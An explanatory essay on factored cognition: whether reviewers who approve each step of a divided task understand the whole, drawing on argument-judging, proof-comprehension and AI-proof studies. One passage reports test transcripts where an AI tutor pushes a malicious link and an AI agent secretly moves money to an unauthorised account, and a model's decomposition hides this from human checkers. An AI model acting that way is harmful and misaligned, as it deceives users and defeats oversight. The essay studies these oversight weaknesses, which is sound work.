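The requester usually plans how to divide a task. Turkomatic, an experimental system, instead guided workers through dividing a complex task as well as carrying it out. According to 1cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a set of study notes on the system, workers without supervision had trouble planning. Workers succeeded on a range of tasks when the researchers recruited more knowledgeable people and let the requester, who knew what the whole task was for, review and edit the work as it progressed.

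*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) examined how workflows constrain complex projects. According to 1cademy's summary, *Implications for Future Design (How Crowdsourcing Workflows Constrain Complex Work)*, the paper concluded that workflows serve people badly when the situation is unpredictable and the goals change, although the structure they provide still matters. Even a good plan can stop fitting the work if it fixes the questions before anyone has learned from the answers. Suppose a Westbrook reviewer, while checking ambulance times, discovers that the main road to Eastgate will close for two years of repairs. The reviewer's question is only about last winter's journeys, so the correct answer is still 41 minutes, which doesn't reflect the closure.

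To keep the overall goal in view, a system called Mechanical Novel had crowdworkers write short stories by alternating between choosing a goal for the whole story and breaking that goal into small revisions. In a field experiment, they produced better stories than a crowd following an ordinary step-by-step workflow. This suggests that divided work improves when people regularly return to the whole, but the experiment compared only the quality of the stories, so it does not show how well any worker understood the finished plot.

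### Judging arguments about films one step at a time

The experiment most like the review at Westbrook is about film criticism. In January 2020, William Saunders and colleagues at Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell true claims from false ones.

An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film took a progressive view of gender relations. The claim was either very probably true or very probably false, and the expert built a case for it either way. The fullest version of the case had the main claim at the top, several subclaims beneath it, and short quotations from the review beneath each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

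Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. This second group was assessing a join, as four of the reviewers at Westbrook do. None of the judges read the review. At least four people judged every step, and the researchers analysed 49 arguments, with about four steps each and 207 in total.

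The researchers then applied a weakest-link rule, which accepts a claim only if every step in its argument passes. To decide whether a step passed, they took a percentile of several judges' probabilities and compared it with a threshold. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A low percentile gives more weight to the most doubtful judges.

With the best settings, the rule accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, giving a precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) of 0.91. It accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims, a recall of 0.42, and classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly, an accuracy of 0.69. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance, so the judges of single steps must have been picking up real information.

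But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the results, to accept the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy fell to 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75%, it fell to 0.55. Calling every claim false would have scored 0.51. A simpler version without the extra layer of subclaims, which placed quotations directly under the main claim, reached an accuracy of 0.65 with its own best settings. Ought concluded that the results didn't show a significant difference between the two versions.

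The judges' wide disagreement about the same steps was part of the problem. They also tended to believe the claims, giving most of them an average probability above 50% even when the expert had deliberately made up a false one. A weakest-link rule, which rejects the whole argument if any step fails, guards against this but also rejects many sound arguments. If reviewers independently approved each sound step 95% of the time, every step of a sound 40-step argument would be approved only about 13% of the time (0.95^40).

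#### Evidence that wasn't there

To learn why false claims got through, the researchers examined nine that passed under the middle setting. In eight, the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing.

One argument was about a review of a film that China had banned. Its main claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached the rest of the world. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The subclaims left this out, and it is easy to read them and agree.

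The judges could see both the main claim and the four subclaims, so they could have noticed that the subclaims, though on the right subject, didn't establish the main claim. The expert assigned to attack the argument couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no sentence in a review states that a piece of evidence is missing. Ought proposed letting critics make their own claims, which would probably catch many such gaps. The equivalent at Westbrook would be a critic who could say "nobody has asked about low-risk births" without citing a document.

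Other errors would have defeated even a very attentive judge. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which fits teenagers well enough. The full review made clear that they were immature people in their twenties. One had graduated from college, for instance, but the clues lay scattered through the text, and a rebuttal had room for only 200 characters. Writing S for the claim, q for the quotation and t for the full text, the researchers describe the general pattern like this:

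P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A judge who sees only q and says that S is probably true has judged correctly on the available evidence but reached the wrong answer. More care, or more judges looking at the same quotation, wouldn't have fixed the mistake, because someone can understand that step and still be misled by it.

#### A paragraph with no telling sentence

The rule also rejected true claims, and some of these depended on passages that are hard to quote. One film review spends a paragraph on the bad luck of a decent woman named Ruth, from a break-in at her house to a stranger in a bar who gives away a plot twist in her new book. No single sentence says that the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is admiring, which a reader can tell from how much the critic enjoys telling the story.

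Ought expects larger trees to handle cases like this, since they would have room to discuss such nuances. That may be right, but someone would still have to read the whole paragraph to notice the nuance. The judge can do that if the step shows the whole paragraph, but when the admiration is spread over an entire review or book, the step has to show all of it, unless someone can summarise the text without losing the tone.

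The researchers list other weaknesses in the study. The expert who wrote each claim also wrote the argument for it, the experts were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose, and the arguments were short because the claims lay close to the text. The researchers warn against applying the results to a broad range of claims.

Each judge wrote a short explanation with every judgement, so the experiment produced 2,722 records of how people understood a single step. It produced no similar records for whole arguments. The judges of the joins were told to assume that the subclaims were true, and a formula produced the final verdict. When the method worked, it gave a reason to believe a claim about a review, even though none of the judges had seen why the claim was true.

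### When a model divides the task and joins the answers

In a more recent experiment, people saw all the steps, but a language model did the last one. Yuzheng Xu and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had a small model, GPT-5-mini, split each question into an average of about nine subtasks. The model answered every subtask and gave a confidence score for each answer. Where the score was below 0.8, a person had to answer instead. People saw the original question and the full list of subtasks with the model's answers, and they could comment on the answers that didn't need replacing. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

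The researchers tried this on 122 questions that were especially difficult for the model, and compared the results with the majority answers of people working without help. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages. The last column covers a larger set of 195 questions, which includes pilot rounds.

| Test | Questions | Right without help | Right with subtasks | Subtasks sent to people |
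|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (looking up linked facts) | 20 | 9 | 11 | 48.6% |
| QuALITY (questions on long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 32.6% |
| BIG-Bench (mainly reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 23.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 21.2% |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 4 | 0 | 4.0% |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2.3% |
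| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 12.5% |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 20.0% |

Scores rose by 10 percentage points on FACTS Search, 25 on QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, and fell by 41.7 on GPQA Diamond. These changes are based on very few questions. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from two, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about textiles. Overall, people scored slightly lower with the subtasks (29.5%) than without them (35.2%), and the model alone scored 37.7%.

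FACTS Search offers the best evidence for dividing tasks. Its questions chain together several facts that can each be looked up separately, such as finding a politician who joined a council in the same year as two other events. People handled nearly half of the lookups, and people and the model together beat both unaided people and the model alone, which scored only 30%.

The larger gain on QuALITY provides much less evidence about people. They received almost none of the subtasks, and the final score of 62.5% was the same as the model's score alone. The result mostly shows that the model read long stories better than the paid participants did.

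On the three deception tests, people had to decide whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The majority was right on 9 of the 17 questions without help, and on none with the subtasks. Xu and colleagues found the reason by reading the subtasks. In one transcript, an AI tutor tries to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided this into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an AI agent secretly moves money to an unauthorised account. The model produced fourteen subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and checking payments, answered them all confidently and sent none to a person.

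All the gardening answers could have been correct. The original question was on the screen, and a person may well have noticed the link, but no subtask included a question about it. This failure is more serious than a wrong answer at one step, because rechecking all ten steps would have found no error. Xu and colleagues suggest instructing the model to ask whether the assistant's behaviour at each point fits its stated purpose. This is probably a partial remedy, but it works only if someone knows beforehand what kind of problem to look for.

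The failures on science and logic questions were less strange. Most of the GPQA Diamond questions that went wrong required several pieces of expert knowledge at once, such as reading a chemical spectrum while working out a molecule's symmetry. The single success was a chemical synthesis that proceeded one reagent at a time. The measured loss may be exaggerated, because the correct answer was always the first option and unaided people chose the first option more often on this test than on others. In some logic puzzles from BIG-Bench, the model translated each character's statement into formal notation with complete confidence, but never created a subtask for working out which statements could be true together. It left this, the whole difficulty of the puzzle, to the step that combined the answers.

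People in this experiment were in a position a little like the director's because they could see the question and all the steps, but they didn't put the answers together. The researchers recorded whether the final answer was right. They didn't ask whether people could see how it followed from the subtasks or would have objected to it. A person who understood the gardening transcript as a whole would have objected at once.

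### Are some problems impossible to divide?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that anyone who had worked in a company could have predicted how the relay would go. He made his case deliberately one-sided and said his considered opinion was kinder. A player had told him that people spent their turns catching up on the notes and repeating one another's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the problem alone.

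Wentworth's best example is writing a contract. A business owner knows what they want from a deal and a lawyer knows the law, but neither knows what the other knows. Even if both are trying to help and can talk as much as they like, Wentworth expects a business owner who is also an expert in contracts to write a much better one than the two of them together. He says the same of a product designer and a software engineer, a pairing he has worked in himself. Businesses have long had good financial reasons to solve this problem, but he thinks they have found no general solution.

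Wentworth accepts that people divide many tasks well, for example on production lines and in competitive markets for interchangeable goods. But a plan to make advanced AI safe by dividing problems works only if nearly all of the problems and their subproblems can be divided, and a single one that can't be could spoil the result.

The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that human organisations may be a poor guide to an idealised tree such as HCH. Economists who explain why firms exist, or why markets fail, nearly always assume that people have different interests. Without that assumption, Dai argued, most of the inefficiencies in their models would disappear. The members of HCH are copies of one person and want the same thing. Their number is also unlimited, so it hardly matters if coordinating them takes a huge amount of work. Dai was sceptical about HCH for other reasons, but wanted to know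 why shared goals and unlimited labour wouldn't overcome the problems of real organisations.

Wentworth answered that conflicting interests aren't the main difficulty. He had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who mostly got along and weren't competing for credit, but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. It is hard to know which part of a large effort produced a good or bad result, even when everyone is honest about it. Another participant described a shared house in the early months of the pandemic whose residents spent hours every week negotiating rules about who could do what. They ended the arguments by charging each person a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they brought home. They trusted one another completely but still needed a price, because nobody could easily tell how much a given risk would harm everyone else.

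Wentworth also worried about which messages people would pass up a tree. Someone far down might ignore their question and instead send back an urgent message for whoever asked the original question. If the message is persuasive, the next person passes it on, whether or not it is true. A very large tree would produce many such messages, and the ones people were most inclined to repeat would reach the top, even if no one along the way had bad intentions.

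Shah pointed out that copies of one system could learn an elaborate way of working together once and then all use it, whereas a company has to teach its methods to each new employee. Wentworth accepted this and said that if so much depends on it, researchers should be testing it on people now.

The deception results lend some support to Wentworth. A single model divided those questions and combined the answers, so no departments were competing and nobody was seeking credit, yet the important question was still left out. The results don't refute Dai, because an unlimited supply of workers could ask many more than ten questions, and one of them might be about the link. Dai's reply is also stronger for problems like the sum of 100, where every part is easy to state, than for the contract, where the owner may not know what to tell the lawyer until after seeing a draft.

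Both of them were arguing about whether a tree would reach good answers. Even if Dai is right, free labour increases the total amount of thought, not how much any one person has thought about. The director at Westbrook could have a million reviewers and still not know which rule led from the four branch answers to the closure.

An engineer who joined the discussion said that on projects with about ten people, everyone constantly explained things to everyone else, so their ideas of the task overlapped heavily. They needed that overlap because the best answer to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, or the discovery that the customer wanted something else. The engineer thought that replacing the ten with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time would have wrecked the project. For the forty reviewers, working like the ten-person team would mean letting those on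 the staffing branch talk to those on the safety branch, which would take each of them many more than ten minutes. One of them might then notice that twelve extra midwives would change both answers.

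## Texts, proofs and programs whose every part is understood

Premise 4 concerns someone who understands every step and every connection between steps. Neither the judges of film reviews nor the relay programmers could really test it, because each judge saw only one step of an argument and each programmer had only ten minutes with somebody else's code. Readers of a short, plainly written text are in roughly the position premise 4 describes, and they can follow every line and still not understand the whole.

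### A passage about sorting things into piles

In 1972 the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson played people a recorded passage about washing clothes that never names its topic. It begins, "The procedure is actually quite simple. First you arrange things into different groups." Later it warns against doing too many things at once and mentions that mistakes can be expensive. The words are all ordinary and the sentences are short.

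Bransford and Johnson told some listeners the topic before playing the recording and others just after it, and never told the rest. The listeners then rated from 1 to 7 how well they had understood the passage and wrote down as much of it as they could remember. The researchers counted how many of its 18 ideas each person recalled.

| When listeners learned the topic | Average comprehension rating (out of 7) | Average ideas recalled (out of 18) |
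|---|---|---|
| Before the passage | 4.50 | 5.83 |
| After the passage | 2.12 | 2.65 |
| Never | 2.29 | 2.82 |

Knowing the topic beforehand roughly doubled both scores, and learning it afterwards didn't help at all. Both groups had the same information by the time they answered, but the people who learned the topic afterwards couldn't use it to connect the sentences as they heard them.

A teaching page, Psychology Rocks' *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, reprints another passage of this kind. The passage says that a newspaper is better than a magazine, the seashore is better than the street, and a rock will serve as an anchor. It makes sense once you know it is about kites. You can make a kite from a sheet of newspaper, the seashore has wind and plenty of room, and the rock holds the string. A reader who doesn't know the topic still understands what it means to prefer a newspaper to a magazine,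 but doesn't know what the newspaper is for.

A defender of premise 4 could reply that listeners who didn't know "things" meant clothes hadn't understood the sentences. That seems fair, but it creates a different problem for factored cognition. If people need to know what the whole is about before they can understand a sentence, they can't understand the sentences separately and then put them together.

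The experiment is only a rough guide to the director's situation. Bransford and Johnson made the passage vague on purpose, and participants' ratings of their own comprehension partly measure a feeling. The director also knows from the start that the forty steps are about closing a maternity ward, and can reread them. Mathematical proofs are a closer comparison, because their terms are precise and the reader knows in advance what the proof is meant to establish.

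### Following a proof line by line

Mejia-Ramos, Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2012), in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, set out what a reader can understand about a proof beyond the meaning of its statements and how each follows from earlier ones. They use an example from number theory that needs only two definitions. A number is monadic if it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, like 5 and 13, and triadic if it leaves a remainder of 3, like 7 and 11. The theorem states that there are infinitely many triadic primes, and the proof runs roughly like this:

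1. The product of two monadic numbers is monadic, because (4a + 1)(4b + 1) = 4(4ab + a + b) + 1.
2. Suppose there are only finitely many triadic primes: 3, p₂, p₃, ..., pₙ.
3. Let M = 4p₂p₃...pₙ + 3.
4. No triadic prime divides M. If 3 did, it would also divide 4p₂p₃...pₙ, and if one of the others did, it would also divide 3. Both are impossible.
5. M is odd, so all its prime factors must be monadic. By step 1, M is monadic too.
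6. But M is triadic, because it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The supposition in step 2 is therefore false.

Mejia-Ramos and colleagues' model has seven types of question. The University of Edinburgh's *Proof comprehension questions* (2021) sorts them into local and holistic questions. The sample questions below are illustrations.

| Level | What the question tests | Sample question |
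|---|---|---|
| Local | Meaning of terms and statements | Is 15 triadic? |
| Local | Logical status of statements | Does the proof claim that step 2 is true? |
| Local | Justification of claims | Why can't 7 divide M? |
| Holistic | Summary of the main ideas | How does the proof reach a contradiction? |
| Holistic | Modular structure | What is step 1 for? |
| Holistic | Transfer to another problem | Would this method work for monadic primes? |
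| Holistic | Illustration with examples | What is M if the list is 3, 7 and 11? |

Step 3 shows most clearly why checking isn't enough. It is a definition, so it can't be false, and anyone checking it has to accept it. Yet the choice of M is the main idea of the proof. If the only triadic primes were 3, 7 and 11, M would be 4 × 7 × 11 + 3 = 311, which is a triadic prime missing from the list. A reader who remembers Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes might instead try 4 times the product of the whole list, including the 3, plus 1. That gives 4 × 3 × 7 × 11 + 1 = 925, or 5 × 5 × 37. Those factors are all monadic, so this choice doesn't lead to a new triadic prime.

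Mejia-Ramos and colleagues suggest giving students a poor choice of M and asking why the proof would then fail. This resembles asking the director which finding would have reversed the advice. The question about monadic primes is similar. The method fails for them because the product of two triadic numbers can be monadic, as in 3 × 7 = 21, so step 1 has no counterpart.

Students sometimes understand the lines of a proof but cannot use its method. Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, tested 300 mathematics undergraduates from leading American departments, who read a proof online and answered questions without looking back at it. One of the proofs used calculus to show that an equation has zero as its only solution. Of the 67 students who read the ordinary version of this proof, 85% correctly answered each of two questions about why a particular claim was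 true, but only 61% saw how the ideas would transfer to another problem. So for each of those two questions, at least 24% of the students answered it correctly but got the transfer question wrong.

The pattern was different for the proof about triadic primes. Of the 33 students who read the ordinary version, 91% could apply it to an example, but only 54% could justify a particular claim. People can evidently understand something about the whole without mastering every step.

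#### Proofs arranged like question trees

Fuller and colleagues mainly wanted to test a 1983 proposal by the mathematician Uri Leron for making proofs easier to understand. Leron suggested presenting a proof in levels, with a summary of the main ideas at the top, how to carry out each one below that, and the details at the bottom. Between levels, the writer could explain why the proof took the course it did, such as why the obvious choice of M fails. A question tree has much the same shape but usually lacks these explanations.

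For the calculus proof, 76% of students who read the version in levels could pick out a good summary, compared with 63% of those who read the ordinary version. For the proof about triadic primes, only 63% of those who read the version in levels could apply the proof to an example, compared with 91% of those who read the ordinary version. These were the only statistically significant differences among the nine questions on the two proofs. The gain in picking out a summary was only just significant, so the loss in applying the proof is better supported.

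In separate interviews, five of six students complained that the levels made them jump around. One had forgotten a claim by the time he reached the part of the proof that relied on it, and drew arrows between the levels to keep track. Another understood the top level of the calculus proof because he had seen many like it, but he couldn't make sense of the top level of the proof about triadic primes. Fuller and colleagues suggest that a summary probably helps readers who already know the methods it mentions.

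If the same is true of decisions, a director with long experience of reorganising hospitals could learn a lot from the four branch answers at the top of the tree, while a newcomer might need to read the 36 leaf answers before making much sense of the top level. Both would have to follow connections across the tree. However, the proofs were short, and the students had hardly any practice with the format.

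### Proofs that a computer has already checked

Mathematicians often separate checking a proof from understanding it. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine research mathematicians about reading published work. All nine said they read proofs for ideas they might use themselves. Six said they sometimes read to check whether a proof was correct, while two said they didn't. One of those two explained that he assumed a proof in a journal was right because others had checked it, so he could concentrate on the ideas.

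In 2026, AI systems made this division of labour much more extreme. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some certified by Lean, a program that checks every inference in a formal proof. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard some calculations are even to approximate. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

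His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards the conjecture for as long as he had known her, so few people were better prepared to read the paper. After an evening with it, she told him that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". The paper relied on earlier work without explaining why that work could be used despite known impossibility results. She asked an AI model what one component of the proof was supposed to guarantee, and the model had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer. She also thought there might still be a proof based on a more natural construction.

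Moshkovitz wanted to know what the component was for and why the known obstacles didn't apply. She could learn neither from a certificate that every inference is valid. Some of her difficulty came from bad writing, and one evening is very little time for a proof of this kind.

Experts can sometimes come to understand an AI's proof fairly quickly. In November, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence announced that an AI system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, admitted that he hadn't yet understood the proof. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had understood it. Four of them had already written an exposition.

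Aaronson did understand why the result matters. The conjecture concerns a formula that takes many yes-or-no inputs and gives a number between 0 and 1. Roughly, if the number varies enough and the formula isn't too complicated, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it. Such a formula can describe the chance that a quantum computer answers yes to a question about some data. An ordinary computer can therefore look up one influential input after another until none is left. The formula is then nearly constant, so for most possible sets of data the ordinary computer can tell what the quantum computer would answer. This means that for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer can't need vastly fewer lookups than an ordinary one.

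Aaronson could explain all of this while taking the conjecture on trust. He knew exactly what the conjecture contributed to the larger argument, so he could also say what it did not affect, including the quantum method for factoring large numbers. A director who had never read the ambulance logs could understand the closure in the same way.

Some proofs are so long that no one could read every step. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one second a line would take about 200 days without a break. To understand the proof, people will need a much shorter account of its ideas.

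#### Explaining a paper on camera

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, require each 2027 submission to include a video in which at least one author explains the work, as evidence that the authors understand it. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why they are studied. The organisers expect such authors to struggle to explain their results or identify the natural next questions, and they don't want speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work.

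STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20 to 30 minute video on why the problem matters, the key ideas behind the proofs, and the main difficulties and how the authors overcame them. Most of these topics concern the work as a whole. The paper must still contain every proof, so the organisers treat an author's understanding as something to assess in addition to correctness.

A recorded talk is a fairly weak test of understanding. Authors may use AI to prepare slides and organise the presentation, and someone could rehearse an explanation they don't fully grasp. Nobody can interrupt a recording to ask what would happen if an assumption were false. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which researchers explain their work without help from AI. These would be harder to pass but would take far more of the examiners' time. The organisers describe their new rules as experiments.

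### What a program's text leaves out

Software reviewers have the same difficulty, and the program they approve will also keep changing. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, which no program text or documentation can fully express. He took this use of "theory" from Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory means being able to do things such as explain, answer questions and argue.

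Naur thought that programmers who have the theory of a program can do three things that a reader can't do from its text alone. They can explain how the program relates to the real-world activities it is meant to help with. They can say why each part is as it is. And when asked to make the program do something new, they can see how the request resembles what the program already does, and so where the change belongs.

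Naur's best example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. The group that wrote it gave the code to a second group, who wanted to extend it. The second group were capable and motivated, and had the annotated code, extensive design notes and personal advice from the first group. Even so, several of their main proposals ignored features that were built into the compiler for such purposes and discussed at length in the documentation. Instead, they suggested patches that would have destroyed the simplicity of the design. The first group saw the problem at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Years later, after other people had extended the compiler without the first group's help, Naur found the original structure still visible but made ineffective by the additions.

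Naur's account covers only one project, and he had a theory to defend. He also claimed that nobody can rebuild the theory of a program from its documents alone. That is probably too strong, because the experts who worked through the Aaronson-Ambainis proof recovered the ideas of an argument that no human had written. But his account shows how someone could approve a long series of sensible changes and still end up with a worse program.

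#### Approving twice as many changes

Programmers usually submit work to a shared program as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague can review one at a time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

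This is good evidence that faster approval need not let through a flood of obviously bad changes. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone understood the program. Developers reverse a change when they notice that it has caused trouble, and the patches in Naur's story might all have worked. The reversal rate could stay flat whether or not fewer people understood why the program is built as it is.

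In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete coding tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave some of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on their understanding of the ideas they had just used. Those with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, a skill people need when supervising AI-written code. The programmers with the assistant weren't significantly faster.

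The experiment tested people learning something new in a short session, so it may not apply to experienced reviewers working on a program they know well. It does show that people can produce working code and understand less about it than if they had written it themselves.

### What a step is for, and what depends on it

Someone who has missed the point of a text, a proof or a program can usually say what each line means, but has trouble saying what it is for and what else would have to change if it were different. You sort laundry into piles so that colours don't run, and if all your clothes were white, one pile might be enough. Step 3 of the proof leaves 3 out of the product because otherwise 3 would divide M and step 4 would fail. Naur's second group could read the compiler's features in the code and the notes, but didn't connect them with the changes they wanted to make.

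Both questions are about how one step relates to others. The director has all forty steps and can look for the answers, but can also approve each step without doing so. At Westbrook, the ambulance time matters because some emergencies in labour become dangerous within minutes. It would matter more if Eastgate were often full and had to send women further on. A person could confirm the 41-minute ambulance time, and then confirm how often Eastgate is full, without connecting the two.

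The authority could ask the system to write beside each step what the step is for and which other answers it affects. Leron's passages between the levels of a proof had a similar purpose. Some of the students Fuller and colleagues interviewed valued these passages, but one thought they made the argument "sound like a story, not a proof". The notes would also add to what the director approves without using.

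### Readers who explain each line to themselves

People may miss the whole because they read the steps passively. There is good experimental evidence that paying better attention to the steps and the links between them improves people's grasp of the whole, as we would expect if this is right.

Hodds, Alcock and Inglis worked with 76 mathematics students at Loughborough University for their 2014 paper, *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*. Half spent about 20 minutes on slides that taught them to pick out the key ideas in each line of a proof and explain the line using earlier lines or what they already knew. The others read about the history of right-angled triangles. Everyone studied the proof about triadic primes, then went through it again one highlighted line at a time, saying aloud whatever helped them understand it.

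Both groups therefore paid attention to every line. The trained students made an average of 11.5 explanatory comments, such as how a line used an earlier result or helped reach the contradiction, compared with 5.8 in the other group. They also made fewer comments like "OK, this makes sense", which is roughly what a reviewer expresses by approving a step.

All the students then took a test with two questions of each of the seven types, so eight of the 14 questions were holistic. The trained students averaged 18.2 marks out of 28 and the others 14.2. The difference was nearly one standard deviation (d = 0.950), a large effect for such a short lesson.

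In a further experiment with an eye tracker, trained students moved their eyes between lines of a proof more often than untrained students did, and scored 7.56 out of 10 compared with 5.56. The researchers then tried the training on 107 first-year students during ordinary lectures. The effect was smaller (d = 0.410), but had shrunk only slightly when they tested the same students on another proof 20 days later (d = 0.350).

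These results support the more demanding reading of premise 4, on which understanding a join means knowing how the answer depends on what lies below it. The students learned a way of reading the lines of the proof, without a summary or a lecture on its main idea, and their understanding of the proof improved. It was still far from complete, since the trained group in the first experiment missed about a third of the marks.

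#### Do local and holistic understanding go together?

Hodds and colleagues also found that students who did well on some types of question tended to do well on the others, and the link was strong enough that a single score could reasonably represent them all. Davies (2020) similarly argues in a doctoral thesis, *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, that comprehension of proofs is a single dimension for students early in a mathematics degree. Davies asked people to summarise a proof while they could see it, then had judges compare many pairs of summaries and decide which in each pair was better.

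If that is right, a person who understands the steps of a short proof well probably understands the whole too, and the distinction between local and holistic questions matters less than it seems. But able, hard-working students may do better on every kind of question even if understanding the steps doesn't give them an understanding of the whole. Putting the proofs in levels also seems to have raised one holistic score and lowered another, which would be odd if all the questions measured the same thing. The training experiments are stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned students to groups at random.

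It may also matter who does the explaining. One group of researchers turned proofs into computer slides, with arrows between related lines and a recorded commentary. According to Hodds and colleagues, students who used the slides retained less than those who spent the same time on the plain text, perhaps because they had less need to work out explanations for themselves. But ready-made explanations aren't always worse. Fuller and colleagues report that students in the same study did better after a lecture, which also explains the proof for them, than after the slides.

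Shen and Tamkin found something similar among the programmers who had an AI assistant. Those who had it write their code or fix their errors generally scored below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked it to explain the code, or asked only about concepts, generally scored 65% or more, about as well as the people who worked without it. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able.

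The director could do the equivalent of the training by stopping at each of the five joins and saying aloud why the answer follows and which findings it needs. At the last join, they would have to say whether the advice followed the staffing rule or the savings rule. If they couldn't, they would at least know what to ask before signing.

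## How a conclusion can be wrong when almost every step checks out

Suppose an argument depends on all 200 of its steps, and each is 99% likely to be right. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.99^200, or about 13%. It would therefore be unreasonable to rely on all the steps together, even though a reviewer could reasonably approve any one of them.

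Premise 2, that the whole is right if every step is right, is true of a valid argument as long as the connections between steps also count as steps. But reviewers only ever learn that each step is probably right, and it doesn't follow that the whole is probably right.

In a 1975 paper on probability and logic, Adams and Levine define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. They cite an elementary theorem, a version of the union bound, that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. To be 95% sure of a conclusion that needs 200 steps, you can divide the remaining 5% equally among them, which gives each step an uncertainty of 0.025%. Each step can then be wrong only once in 4,000 times. For the forty steps at Westbrook, the limit is once in 800, and a reviewer with ten minutes and an ambulance log probably can't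 be that reliable.

The bound is a worst case. If the ambulance took 43 minutes instead of 41, one answer would be wrong but the closure might still be right. Errors may also occur together. With 200 steps that are each 99% reliable, the chance that all are right could be as low as zero, if the mistakes were spread out so that every attempt contained at least one, or as high as 99%, if one rare event caused them all. This is why mathematicians can trust the AI-generated proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Aaronson reported in 2026, even though it runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A person checking it who misjudged one line in a million would make about 17 mistakes. Lean applies the same small set of rules to every line, so the remaining doubt is mostly about those rules and whether the formal statement matches the theorem.

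### An author who expects a mistake

In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described a related puzzle, the preface paradox. A writer has checked every statement in a new book and believes each one. Readers found mistakes in the writer's earlier books, so the writer also believes that something in this one is false and says so in the preface. Each belief is reasonable, but they can't all be true. Makinson distinguished between whether each belief is rational and whether the whole set is.

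The director at Westbrook could be in the writer's position. If each of the forty answers is 98% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, there is a 55% chance that at least one is wrong. The director should then believe each answer and also believe that at least one of the forty is wrong. This is reasonable, and it stops looking paradoxical once the director assigns a probability of 98% to each answer being right and 45% to all forty being right. But the authority's paperwork has spaces for forty approvals and no space to record the director's belief that at least one of them is a mistake.

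### Five reports with the same assumption

Several separate reasons for a conclusion can protect it against an error in any one of them. Suppose five reports each conclude, on different grounds, that Eastgate can cope with the extra births. Each is 10% likely to be wrong, and the conclusion holds if even one is right. If the reports are independent, all five are wrong once in 100,000 cases (0.1^5).

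Now suppose all five reports use the same forecast of births in the district. The forecast has an 8% chance of being wrong, and if it is, every report is wrong. If the forecast is right, each report still has about a 2.2% chance of being wrong for reasons of its own, so its total chance of error is still 10%. The chance that all five are wrong is now about 8%, which is 8,000 times what it was before. A reviewer who assessed each report separately and perfectly would give each one the same 10% chance of error in both cases.

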